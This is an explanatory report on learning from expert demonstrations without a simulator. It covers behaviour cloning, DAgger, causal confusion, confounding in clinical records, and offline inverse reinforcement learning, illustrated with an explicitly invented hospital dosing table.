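# Learning from demonstration when simulators are unavailable and data collection is risky

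## The setting: expert records, no simulator and costly trials

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of an expert doing the job. The expert may be a surgeon, a pilot or a plant operator, and the record may be a video, a sensor log or a medical chart. Roboticists have used the approach since the 1990s. In *Which AI for robotics?*, Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) credit it with enabling robots to catch objects in flight after learning from small sets of examples. The other main approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation.

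Hospitals, trading firms and industrial plants have years of records of what skilled people did, and they would often like to improve on those people's decisions. But they can rarely let a half-trained program learn by trial and error on patients, money or machinery, and they seldom have a simulator good enough to train it in instead. The program therefore has to learn mostly from the records.

### Decisions that follow one another

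The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some *state* (a patient's blood pressure, age and laboratory results), and the decision-maker picks an *action* (a dose). The system then moves to a new state. This *transition* is partly random, so the same dose in the same state can lead to different results. Each step also yields a *reward*, a number that scores how well things are going, such as 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The policy's *value* is the average total reward from following it.

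In the notation of Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ picks $a$ in $s$. The value of the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

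Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over every course of events that $\pi$ could produce, weighted by probability. The number $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a treatment always ends after $H$ steps, the sum stops there.

The Markov assumption is that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, so once you know the state and the action, the earlier history adds nothing. A chess position comes close to meeting this assumption, but a medical chart usually leaves out too much.

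### Why trial and error takes so many trials

An ordinary reinforcement-learning program starts without $P$ or $R$. It tries actions, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. It generally has to take an action to learn that it is bad, and it has to do so many times and in many states because results vary by chance. A dose given at noon may show its effect only at midnight, so the program also has to work out which of the day's decisions caused that effect.

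Theory puts a figure on this. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a proof that a program can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value after a number of complete runs, or episodes, that grows as

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ count the states and actions and $H$ counts the steps in an episode. No algorithm can beat that rate on every problem of a given size. Take a toy hospital with 100 states, two doses and ten decisions per patient. Let each decision earn at most one point, so that no patient can bring in more than ten, and ask for a policy within half a point of the best. The formula gives 100 × 2 × 1,000 / 0.25, which is 800,000 patients, before any constants.

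That is a worst-case figure, and real problems often have structure that a program can exploit. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such results, this structure reduces the factors $S$ and $A$, but the figure still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with a power of $H$. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in practice, programs typically need billions of interactions on hard problems, which would take hundreds of years to gather in the physical world.

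A program can play billions of games of Go against itself because losing a game does no harm. Billard and colleagues point out that in robotics, failed attempts would destroy too many robots, and with flying robots they would endanger people. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partly trained programs on working chemical plants as unsafe and expensive. Jiang and Xie make the same point about medicine, where the environment the program would experiment on includes the patients. For these reasons, developers usually turn to a simulator.

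### Why an accurate simulator is hard to build

A simulator stands in for the transition probabilities $P$ by returning a next state for a given state and action. The rules of Go do this perfectly. Patients, markets and plants have no such rules, and they are hard to simulate for different reasons.

Much of a patient's relevant physiology goes unmeasured. Two people with identical charts can be in quite different condition, and a simulator that starts from the chart cannot distinguish them. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of patient simulators fit to data, notes that a simulated patient can look plausible for the wrong reasons when information such as disease stage, earlier response to treatment or the hospital's own habits is missing. The review also raises a causal problem, which is that a model trained on past charts learns what tended to happen to the people whom doctors chose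 to treat in a certain way. That can differ a lot from what the treatment would do to somebody else.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) fits a model to MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and states that the model captures associations under past care rather than causal effects. The paper therefore uses the model to study queues and bed capacity, and makes no claim about how a delay in care would change survival.

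One well-known exception is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of automatic insulin control. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) concludes from this case that a simulator can fill such a role for a narrowly defined purpose, after extensive checks against clinical data. Nobody has a comparable simulator for patients in septic shock.

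Markets pose a different difficulty, because other traders react to one's own orders. A firm can replay yesterday's order book (the offers to buy and sell at each price), but the replay contains only what others did without the firm's new order. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, warn that a simulator that omits these reactions overstates profits and understates risk. They find this flaw even in a respected model of the order book, in which a large purchase moves the price while it is under way, but the market then behaves as if the purchase had never happened. Their own simulator adds a lasting reaction. They built it for shares whose minimum price step is large relative to the price, and tested it on four of them.

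The missing market reaction matters more when orders are larger. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes a replay test on a single futures contract that added the program's trades to the day's recorded volume. The paper treats this as a mild assumption when the program accounts for 4.5% of trading and a strained one at 6.9%. A small trader can therefore learn something from a replay that would mislead a large one.

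Engineers can begin modelling an industrial plant from its physics, but the equations stop matching the plant as it changes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that loses efficiency with age, owners who add components, and manufacturers who do not disclose how their controllers work. In its case study, engineers calibrated a simulator of a research factory's heating network until its energy totals came within 6% of the measured ones over two days. In the simulator, a learned policy ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rule-based controller. On the real network, the learned policy cost 8.6 cents and the existing controller 8.3.

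The real test lasted three days for each controller, and the two runs began from different conditions, so the 0.3-cent difference is weak evidence of which controller is better. These limitations less easily explain why the predicted saving of 1.6 cents did not appear.

A simulator of a machine as designed would not include its later upgrades or faults. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, worked on a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber for fusion experiments, for which no accurate simulator of the relevant behaviour exists. They had records from more than a decade of operation, but the machine had been upgraded several times in that period, so operators cannot repeat an old experiment by sending the same commands. On the day of their own test, some of the heating equipment malfunctioned, which they describe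 as common.

Without a simulator, one option is to train a model on the records to predict the next state, and let the program practise in this *learned model*. Anything missing from the records will also be missing from the model. A small example shows what can be missing.

### A thousand invented patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with low blood pressure. Each got a drug that raises it, at either the standard or the high dose. (The figures are invented, and later sections return to them.)

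| Severity | Dose | Patients | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Standard | 500 | 450 | 90.0% |
| Mild | High | 100 | 85 | 85.0% |
| Severe | Standard | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Severe | High | 390 | 234 | 60.0% |
| All | Both | 1,000 | 777 | 77.7% |

This is a one-step decision problem. Severity is the state, the dose is the action, and the reward is 1 for a patient who survives. The table is *logged data*, a fixed record of states, actions and outcomes that the learner cannot add to. The policy that produced it, the *behaviour policy*, gave the standard dose to 83% of mild cases and the high dose to 97.5% of severe ones. Its survival rate of 77.7% is a direct count of outcomes among the patients the doctors treated.

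The behaviour policy that generated the records may not consist only of decisions by experts such as doctors. *HOFLON* (2025) notes that in process plants this policy is unknown and may be any mixture of manual operation and automatic supervision.

The simplest use of such records is to copy the expert. The basic method, behaviour cloning, learns to predict the dose from the severity. It needs only a *demonstration*, a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them, so it doesn't use the hospital's survival column. An accurate copy should do about as well as the doctors did on similar patients.

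A program can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the expert wants, by looking for a reward that would explain the expert's choices. In principle, it doesn't need the survival column either, since the reward is what it is trying to find. But it does need some idea of where each action leads, because a choice reveals a preference only among the consequences the expert expected. Since 39 in 40 severe patients got the high dose, the program might conclude that the doctors thought the drug's side effects were worth bearing in severe cases. A variant infers rules about what experts avoid, such as leaving severe patients on the standard dose. Both methods pick up the doctors' beliefs about the drug along with their aims, and those beliefs may be wrong.

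A program needs data on outcomes to improve on the expert. Offline reinforcement learning methods use records of the form $(s, a, r, s')$, which contain the state, the action, the reward and the next state. In the invented hospital, a program that simply chose the dose with the higher recorded survival rate would give everyone the standard dose, since its rates are higher in both comparisons (90% against 85%, and 80% against 60%). This would reverse nearly all of the doctors' decisions for the 400 severe patients.

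### Coverage, distribution shift and confounding

The evidence for that reversal comes from ten severe patients on the standard dose, eight of whom survived. If two more had died, the survival rate would have been 60%, the same as on the high dose. A standard 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so for severe patients the standard dose could be much better than the high dose or a good deal worse.

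*Coverage* is how well the logged data include the states and actions that a new policy would produce. The basic mathematical condition given by Jiang and Xie requires only that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same state. A treatment given to ten patients in 400 meets this condition, but ten patients are little basis for treating the next 400. A program that searches for the highest survival rate will tend to choose such rarely tried treatments, because chance affects their recorded survival rates most. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, similarly warns that a policy learned from real records may recommend rare actions exactly where the data support them least.

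*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations in the data and those a new policy meets. A one-step table understates it because each decision affects the situations that follow. Suppose the doctors had to decide again the next morning. The records would hold the morning-after condition of 390 severe patients who had received the high dose, and of only ten who had not. If a program put all severe patients on the standard dose, by morning they would all be in the second group, for which it has few records. Each further decision could take it further from the data. Shift can also come from outside, such as when the program is moved to another hospital or a pump is replaced.

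*Confounding* arises when something influences both the action and the outcome, as severity does here. Of the 510 patients on the standard dose, 458 (89.8%) survived, compared with 319 of the 490 (65.1%) on the high dose. Most of this gap arises because doctors tended to give more of the drug to sicker people. Of the standard-dose patients, 98% were mild cases, while 80% of the high-dose patients were severe ones. If the dose made no difference and every patient had the average chance of survival for their severity (89.2% if mild, 60.5% if severe), the survival rates would still be 88.6% on the standard dose and 66.4% on the high dose.

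A program can remove this distortion by comparing patients of similar severity, provided the records include severity. Without that column, the gap of almost 25 points remains, and nothing in the records explains it. According to Zhao, the core problem of learning treatments from intensive-care data is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives a particularly dangerous example, in which doctors withdraw treatment from dying patients when the aim of care changes to comfort. A program that lacks this context may learn to recommend withdrawal.

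Confounding also doesn't shrink as the records grow. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines the problem in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and argues that using an observed outcome such as survival as the reward can carry the confounding into the reward. In the invented hospital, ten times as many patients would mean a hundred severe cases on the standard dose, and chance would matter less. But perhaps the doctors withheld the high dose from those patients because they were sitting up and talking, and nobody entered that in the chart. Then their 80% survival rate reflects the condition they were in, and adding more such patients wouldn't change that.

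## What theory says about copying the expert

Behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy the expert, is ordinary supervised learning, like training a spam filter. The program adjusts its policy until its predictions fit the expert's recorded actions. It doesn't compare treatments, so it can't rate a dose as better just because healthier patients received it.

A *loss* measures how badly they fit. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for every action that differs from the expert's and nothing otherwise, so its average is simply the error rate. The *log loss* looks at the probability the policy gave to the action the expert actually took, and charges minus the logarithm of it. A policy that gave that action 90% pays 0.1, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ decisions each ($T$ is the $H$ of the earlier formula), cloning with log loss picks the policy that minimises

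$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), which studies arthritis and sepsis, notes that clinical researchers have long estimated the same probabilities under the name propensity estimation. Sometimes the record doesn't contain the actions. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body, and the researchers had to infer what the clinicians did from what happened next. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rose from 50 to 100 mmHg, they assumed a clinician had acted. Oxygen pressure can presumably also rise for other reasons, and the program would then be copying a decision that no clinician made.

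### How one mistake leads to the next

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small neural network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau first trained it on simulated road images. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that it later learned from a human driver in under five minutes.

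A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so five minutes of good driving contain almost no views of the road from the verge. If the network steers slightly too far left, the camera shows a scene a little unlike the training examples, the next prediction is a little less reliable, and the vehicle drifts further. The driver would have corrected this at once, but the recording doesn't show how, because the driver never got into that position. Spam filters don't have this problem, because misfiling one message doesn't change which message arrives next.

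Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J$ now be the expected total *cost* of a policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate in the states the expert visits. Then, for an expert $\pi^*$ and a copy $\hat\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the copy does what the expert would have done, so it stays in states the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. In the worst case, the copy's loss at every step from then on is 1 higher than the expert's would have been, which adds at most $T$. Summing over all the steps, the copy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)$, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$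 is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 25, half the largest possible total cost. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the extra cost does grow as $T^2$. This can happen when all the errors fall on the first decision. An average error rate of 1% over 50 decisions allows the copy to get the first decision wrong in half of all runs and make no other errors in the expert's states. If the copy cannot recover from a wrong first decision, those runs cost 50 each, and the average over all runs is 25.

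If the copy instead has a 1% chance of error at each step, and a mistake spoils that step and all later ones, about 11 steps are spoiled on average. Both cases assume that mistakes can't be corrected. In a process that settles down by itself, a wrong action might do little harm beyond the step where it happens.

### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert provides some demonstrations, and the program trains a policy on them. The program then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labelled states to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the data include states the policy reaches by mistake, such as a car drifting onto the verge, and the expert's action in each.

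Here, let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. To see why, compare a run in which the learner acts for $t$ steps and the expert finishes with one in which the expert takes over a step earlier. They differ in a single decision, which the learner gets wrong with probability $\varepsilon_t$, so the swap adds at most $u\varepsilon_t$ to the expected cost. Going from an all-expert run to an all-learner run takes $T$ such swaps, which together add at most $uT\varepsilon$.

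With $u = 1$, the same figures give 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 instead of 25. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that doesn't grow with $T$, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because a 1% error rate may be harder to reach on the messier states the learner itself visits. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 25.

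DAgger requires running the unfinished policy, which is a problem in a hospital. The policy would give a patient the wrong dose, the patient would get worse, and the doctor would then say what they would have ordered. Even for driving, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. A person can stand next to a robot arm and take over when it goes wrong, but few of the settings in this report allow this.

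Reducing the labelling effort doesn't remove this obstacle. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that asks the expert about only one state per run. They prove that it needs less expert effort than cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes easily and labelling a state doesn't take too much more effort than recording a decision. On several simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. But each label requires a new run of the learner's current policy, so the method saves the expert's time by using more of these runs, which a hospital can't offer.

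### When longer tasks need not be harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that cloning from a fixed record can do much better than the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound suggests, provided it uses log loss. As Li and Zhang restate the result, if the total reward lies between 0 and $R$ and the program chooses among $B$ candidate policies, the copy falls short of the expert by at most about

$$\frac{R \log B}{n}$$

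The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. Cao and Xie (2026) give this form in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*.

The probability of a complete demonstration is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for the transitions. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the summed log loss selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations were most likely. Because the program fits whole runs, its accuracy depends on how many runs it has seen and how many policies it must choose between. This doesn't contradict the older bound, which takes the per-step error rate as given. A copy that gets half of all first decisions wrong departs from the expert in half of all runs, and a few dozen demonstrations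 would be enough to reveal the error.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations of 50 decisions each give a bound of 50 × 13.8 / 1,000, or about 0.7, before constants. For experts whose choices vary, the bound becomes $T\sqrt{\log B / n}$, or about 5.9. This weaker bound applies to the invented doctors, because they did not treat all patients of the same recorded severity alike.

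The result also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the horizon penalty comes back when it isn't. Cloning with log loss can then produce a policy whose error, measured as a squared distance between distributions of whole runs, is of order $T$ times that of the best candidate. They prove that any method that adds up a loss step by step faces a penalty of this order in the worst case. A different estimator avoids the penalty but takes too much computation to be practical. One reason they give for the expert's policy not being among the candidates is that the expert uses the full history while the copy sees only the current state. I expect this to be common in hospitals, because doctors remember how a patient was on earlier days.

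*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as setting an infusion rate or a valve position, a copy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable and the expert is smooth and predictable. The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish from the demonstrations. The expert's way of stabilising one system destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates closely will make one of them unstable. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a similarly smooth, predictable policy, including inverse and offline reinforcement learning.

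The exponential growth can sometimes be avoided. In their simulations, policies that committed to several actions at a time did better. They also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's actions keep the system stable. If the system is unstable and the data lack that spread, no method that relies on the demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case.

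Another option is to sort the actions into bins, such as five dose ranges. Cao and Xie show that the error from binning grows only polynomially with the number of steps if the system is stable and the binned policy changes smoothly from state to state. More demonstrations don't remove the error from rounding each action to a bin.

### Copying the wrong cue

*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues describe a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on what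 is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

In a hospital, for example, nurses might start checking a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes once a doctor has ordered the high dose. A program trained on these charts could learn to give the high dose to patients who are already getting frequent checks.

Testing on unused records won't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from a realistic video game, in which one policy received the car's recent path as input and another didn't. The first policy predicted the expert's actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance the second did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

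The researchers added the previous action to the input of simple control tasks and games. Some policies then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as before, and others failed completely. More data of the same kind can therefore help, but not reliably. Their remedy is to train policies that use different subsets of the inputs, then find the right one by asking the expert about chosen states or by running the candidates and comparing rewards. Asking the expert requires one who is still available, and running the candidates requires the trials that a hospital wants to avoid.

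### Experts who know more than the record

The opposite failure occurs when the real cause of the expert's action is missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes two versions, one where the expert knows about the missing factor and one where the expert doesn't. In its airline ticket example, the people who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and events that nobody logged, but they don't know about the fluctuating operating costs that also change the actual prices.

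In the first version, a copy can at best average the expert's likely actions over all the possibilities consistent with the history. Suppose again that the invented doctors gave ten severe patients the standard dose instead of the high one because those patients were sitting up and talking, which nobody charted. A copy given only severity will choose 2.5% of severe patients at random for the standard dose. This matches the doctors' proportion, but more charts of the same kind would not help the copy identify the right patients.

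In the second version, the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise, and the same noise affects the states that follow. Cloning then learns the intention plus whatever noise the history predicts, and a longer record doesn't remove this bias either. Shao and colleagues remove it by assuming that the noise adds to the action and fades after a known number of steps. History older than that is unrelated to the present noise, so the program can use it to separate intention from noise. Their method beat earlier ones on a toy ticket-pricing problem and simulated robot tasks. It works less well the longer the noise lasts, and without some such assumptions the expert's policy generally can't be recovered.

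This makes it hard for a developer to decide what to put in the state. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) argues that the state must retain enough information to predict the treatment, including anything that affects both treatment and outcome. A patient's history can restore some of what the doctor knew, but it also contains the previous dose, and previous actions misled the policies that de Haan and colleagues tested.

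### The ceiling on imitation

All these bounds measure how far the copy falls short of the expert, not how good the expert is. A perfect copy of the invented doctors, treating similar patients, would keep survival at 77.7%.

A program can do slightly better than that figure by always choosing the doctors' most common dose for each severity, which removes their occasional departures. If the table's rates are accurate, standard doses for all mild cases and high doses for all severe ones would yield 78.0%. Giving everyone the standard dose would yield 86.0%, but cloning can't discover this because it ignores outcomes. Methods that use outcomes often deliberately lower their estimates for options tried on as few as ten patients.

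Doctors also differ in skill, so a program that copies all of them learns their average habits. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) tries to imitate the best of them. Its method ranks whole demonstrations and then spreads each rank over the individual decisions, on the assumption that most decisions in a patient's stay are routine and only a few determine whether the patient goes into shock. This could raise the limit on the program's performance from the average clinician's level to the best one's. But the weighting depends on outcomes, which reintroduces confounding. A doctor who happened to treat milder cases would look more skilled, and the program would copy that doctor more closely.

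## What theory says about inferring the expert's goal

A policy copied from the invented doctors would give severe patients the high dose, but it would learn only which dose went with which patient, not why. If the hospital bought a new device for supporting blood pressure, the policy would therefore keep ordering the old doses.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the expert's goal by searching for a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximise. Ng and Russell (2000) formulated this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

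Inferring the expert's reward is useful for tasks where people can't easily write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver constantly balances competing aims but would struggle to state exactly how much each one matters. Their method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it much easier to read than a reward in the form of a neural network. If a hospital's program gave kidney damage a weight near zero, for example, doctors could see this and object before anyone used it.

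A reward may also carry over to new conditions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a concise statement of preferences that stays useful when the task changes slightly. Economists want to know people's goals for a similar reason. People change their decision rules when circumstances change, so a rule fitted to old behaviour predicts new behaviour badly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this argument to the economist Robert Lucas and ask when behaviour is enough to determine the reward.

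### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If every outcome has a reward of zero, no policy is better than any other, so whatever the doctors did was optimal. The same is true for any other constant reward. Cao and colleagues also describe a less trivial case, in which the reward is positive for the expert's usual action in each state and zero for every other action. This reward perfectly explains an expert who always makes the same choice in the same state, but maximizing it just means copying the expert.

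Ambiguity about the expert's reward may not matter for imitation. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to interpret the reward or use it under new conditions.

Many methods narrow the choice with the *maximum-entropy* model, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation of IRL. The model assumes that the expert sometimes takes a worse action, but that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on as usual. The probability of each action is then

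$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}$$

This formula follows if the expert maximises total reward plus $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of the choices, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the actions. The expert nearly always takes the best action when $\lambda$ is close to zero, but the choices become close to random when $\lambda$ is large.

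### What the invented doctors seem to want

The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the difference between their $Q$ values, in units of $\lambda$, because the shared denominator cancels. The invented doctors gave 390 severe patients the high dose and 10 the standard dose, a ratio of 39, so their implied preference for the high dose is log 39, or 3.66. Among mild patients, 500 got the standard dose and 100 the high dose, so the implied preference for the standard dose is log 5, or 1.61.

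Nobody knows $\lambda$, but we can convert these numbers into differences in survival by making an assumption. Suppose the doctors cared only about survival and were right about mild patients, whose recorded survival was 5 percentage points higher on the standard dose. Then 1.61 units correspond to 5 points and 3.66 units to about 11, so the doctors must have expected the high dose to raise survival among severe patients by about 11 points, whereas recorded survival was 20 points lower on the high dose.

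The doctors may have been wrong about the drug. A standard IRL program assumes that the expert's choices serve the expert's goal, so it interprets a choice based on a mistaken belief as evidence of a preference.

Chance is another possibility, because only ten severe patients got the standard dose, too few to show which dose saves more severe patients. Those ten are enough to show what the doctors preferred, since the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 3.66 runs from about 3.0 to 4.3, or odds between 21 to 1 and 73 to 1.

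Confounding would also produce the conflict if those ten patients were the ones sitting up and talking. Or the doctors may have been pursuing a goal other than survival, or following a hospital rule. Such a rule limits their choices and calls for a different kind of inference.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the world responds, starting from a prior assumption about how accurate those beliefs are. The result depends heavily on this assumption because different beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Doctors who wrongly think the high dose saves lives could order exactly the same doses as doctors who knowingly accept more deaths for some other benefit. A strong prior that doctors understand their drugs would favour the second explanation.

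### Longer treatments leave more room for doubt

In the one-step table, the maximum-entropy model at least fixes the difference in reward between the two doses, up to the unknown $\lambda$. With several decisions in a row, it doesn't fix even that, because $Q$ combines the reward now with the rewards to come. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any numbers $v(s)$ one cares to assign to the states, the reward

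$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the expert's policy $\pi$. The toy hospital with 100 states and two doses has 200 rewards to determine. Complete knowledge of the doctors' policy supplies only 100 independent numbers, one probability per state, so 100 remain free.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of severe patients on the high dose are stable by morning, compared with 20% on the standard dose. If $\lambda = 1$ and we ignore discounting and everything after that morning, two different rewards fit the doctors' choices equally well. One gives 3.66 for ordering the high dose, whatever happens next. The other gives 9.15 for a patient who is stable in the morning and nothing for the dose itself. Stability is 40 percentage points more likely on the high dose, so the second reward also favors that dose by 0.4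 × 9.15 = 3.66.

Now the hospital buys the new device, and 60% of patients become stable on either dose. Under the first reward, the doctors should still order the high dose for 39 patients in 40, but under the second they should have no preference. We can't tell from the old records which prediction is right. Using the first reward means assuming that the doctors ignored the next morning, and Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

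Records from before and after the device was introduced could reveal the expert's reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to a constant if both experts have the same reward and their actions have sufficiently different effects in the two settings. Behaviour from experts who discount the future at different rates can also determine the reward.

The proof assumes that both policies and all the transition probabilities are known exactly. With real data, small differences between the settings help little. If the device only raised stability on the standard dose from 20% to 22%, the first reward would predict 10 standard doses among 400 severe patients, and the second 12. Two hospitals might differ more, but their doctors might also have different goals.

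### Doing without the simulator

A program can get the preferences in a one-step table by counting. For longer treatments, it has to work out what each candidate reward would lead an expert to do. The classical procedure guesses a reward, trains a policy to maximise it, compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's, adjusts the reward and repeats. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that each round therefore requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. By the worst-case formula, the toy hospital would need 800,000 patients for each guess.

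*Offline IRL* uses only the records. One approach avoids the inner problem by learning $Q$ directly. The formula above turns any $Q$ into a policy, so the program can search for a $Q$ whose policy matches the expert's choices. It can then recover the reward by subtracting from $Q$ the discounted value of the next state, which it estimates from recorded transitions.

The 2021 method IQ-Learn learns $Q$ this way, with uneven results. Zeng and colleagues left its scores out of their comparison because its performance was unstable. *OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulated robots. With only expert data, it matched the expert on a one-legged hopper, scoring 3,615 against 3,596, but on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 2,051 against the expert's 12,174. When random actions made up half the data, its half-cheetah score fell to about 2.

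Other methods keep the inner problem but let the policy practise in a learned model. Zeng and colleagues' method, Offline ML-IRL, works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on recorded transitions to predict the next state. These records need not come from experts.
2. Subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the networks' predictions are very uncertain, which discourages the policy from straying far from the data.
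3. Improve the policy a little for the current reward, using the learned model.
4. Take one expert demonstration and one run of the policy in the learned model, and adjust the reward so that the demonstration's total rises relative to the run's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, changing the reward slowly enough for the policy to keep up.

Offline ML-IRL looks for the reward whose best policy gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. Behaviour cloning minimises the same log loss but can pick any policy that fits, while Offline ML-IRL must pick one that is best for some reward in the learned model. That restriction can help where demonstrations are missing. If nobody recorded the expert driver on the verge, a reward for staying in the lane and a good model of steering could still imply the right correction.

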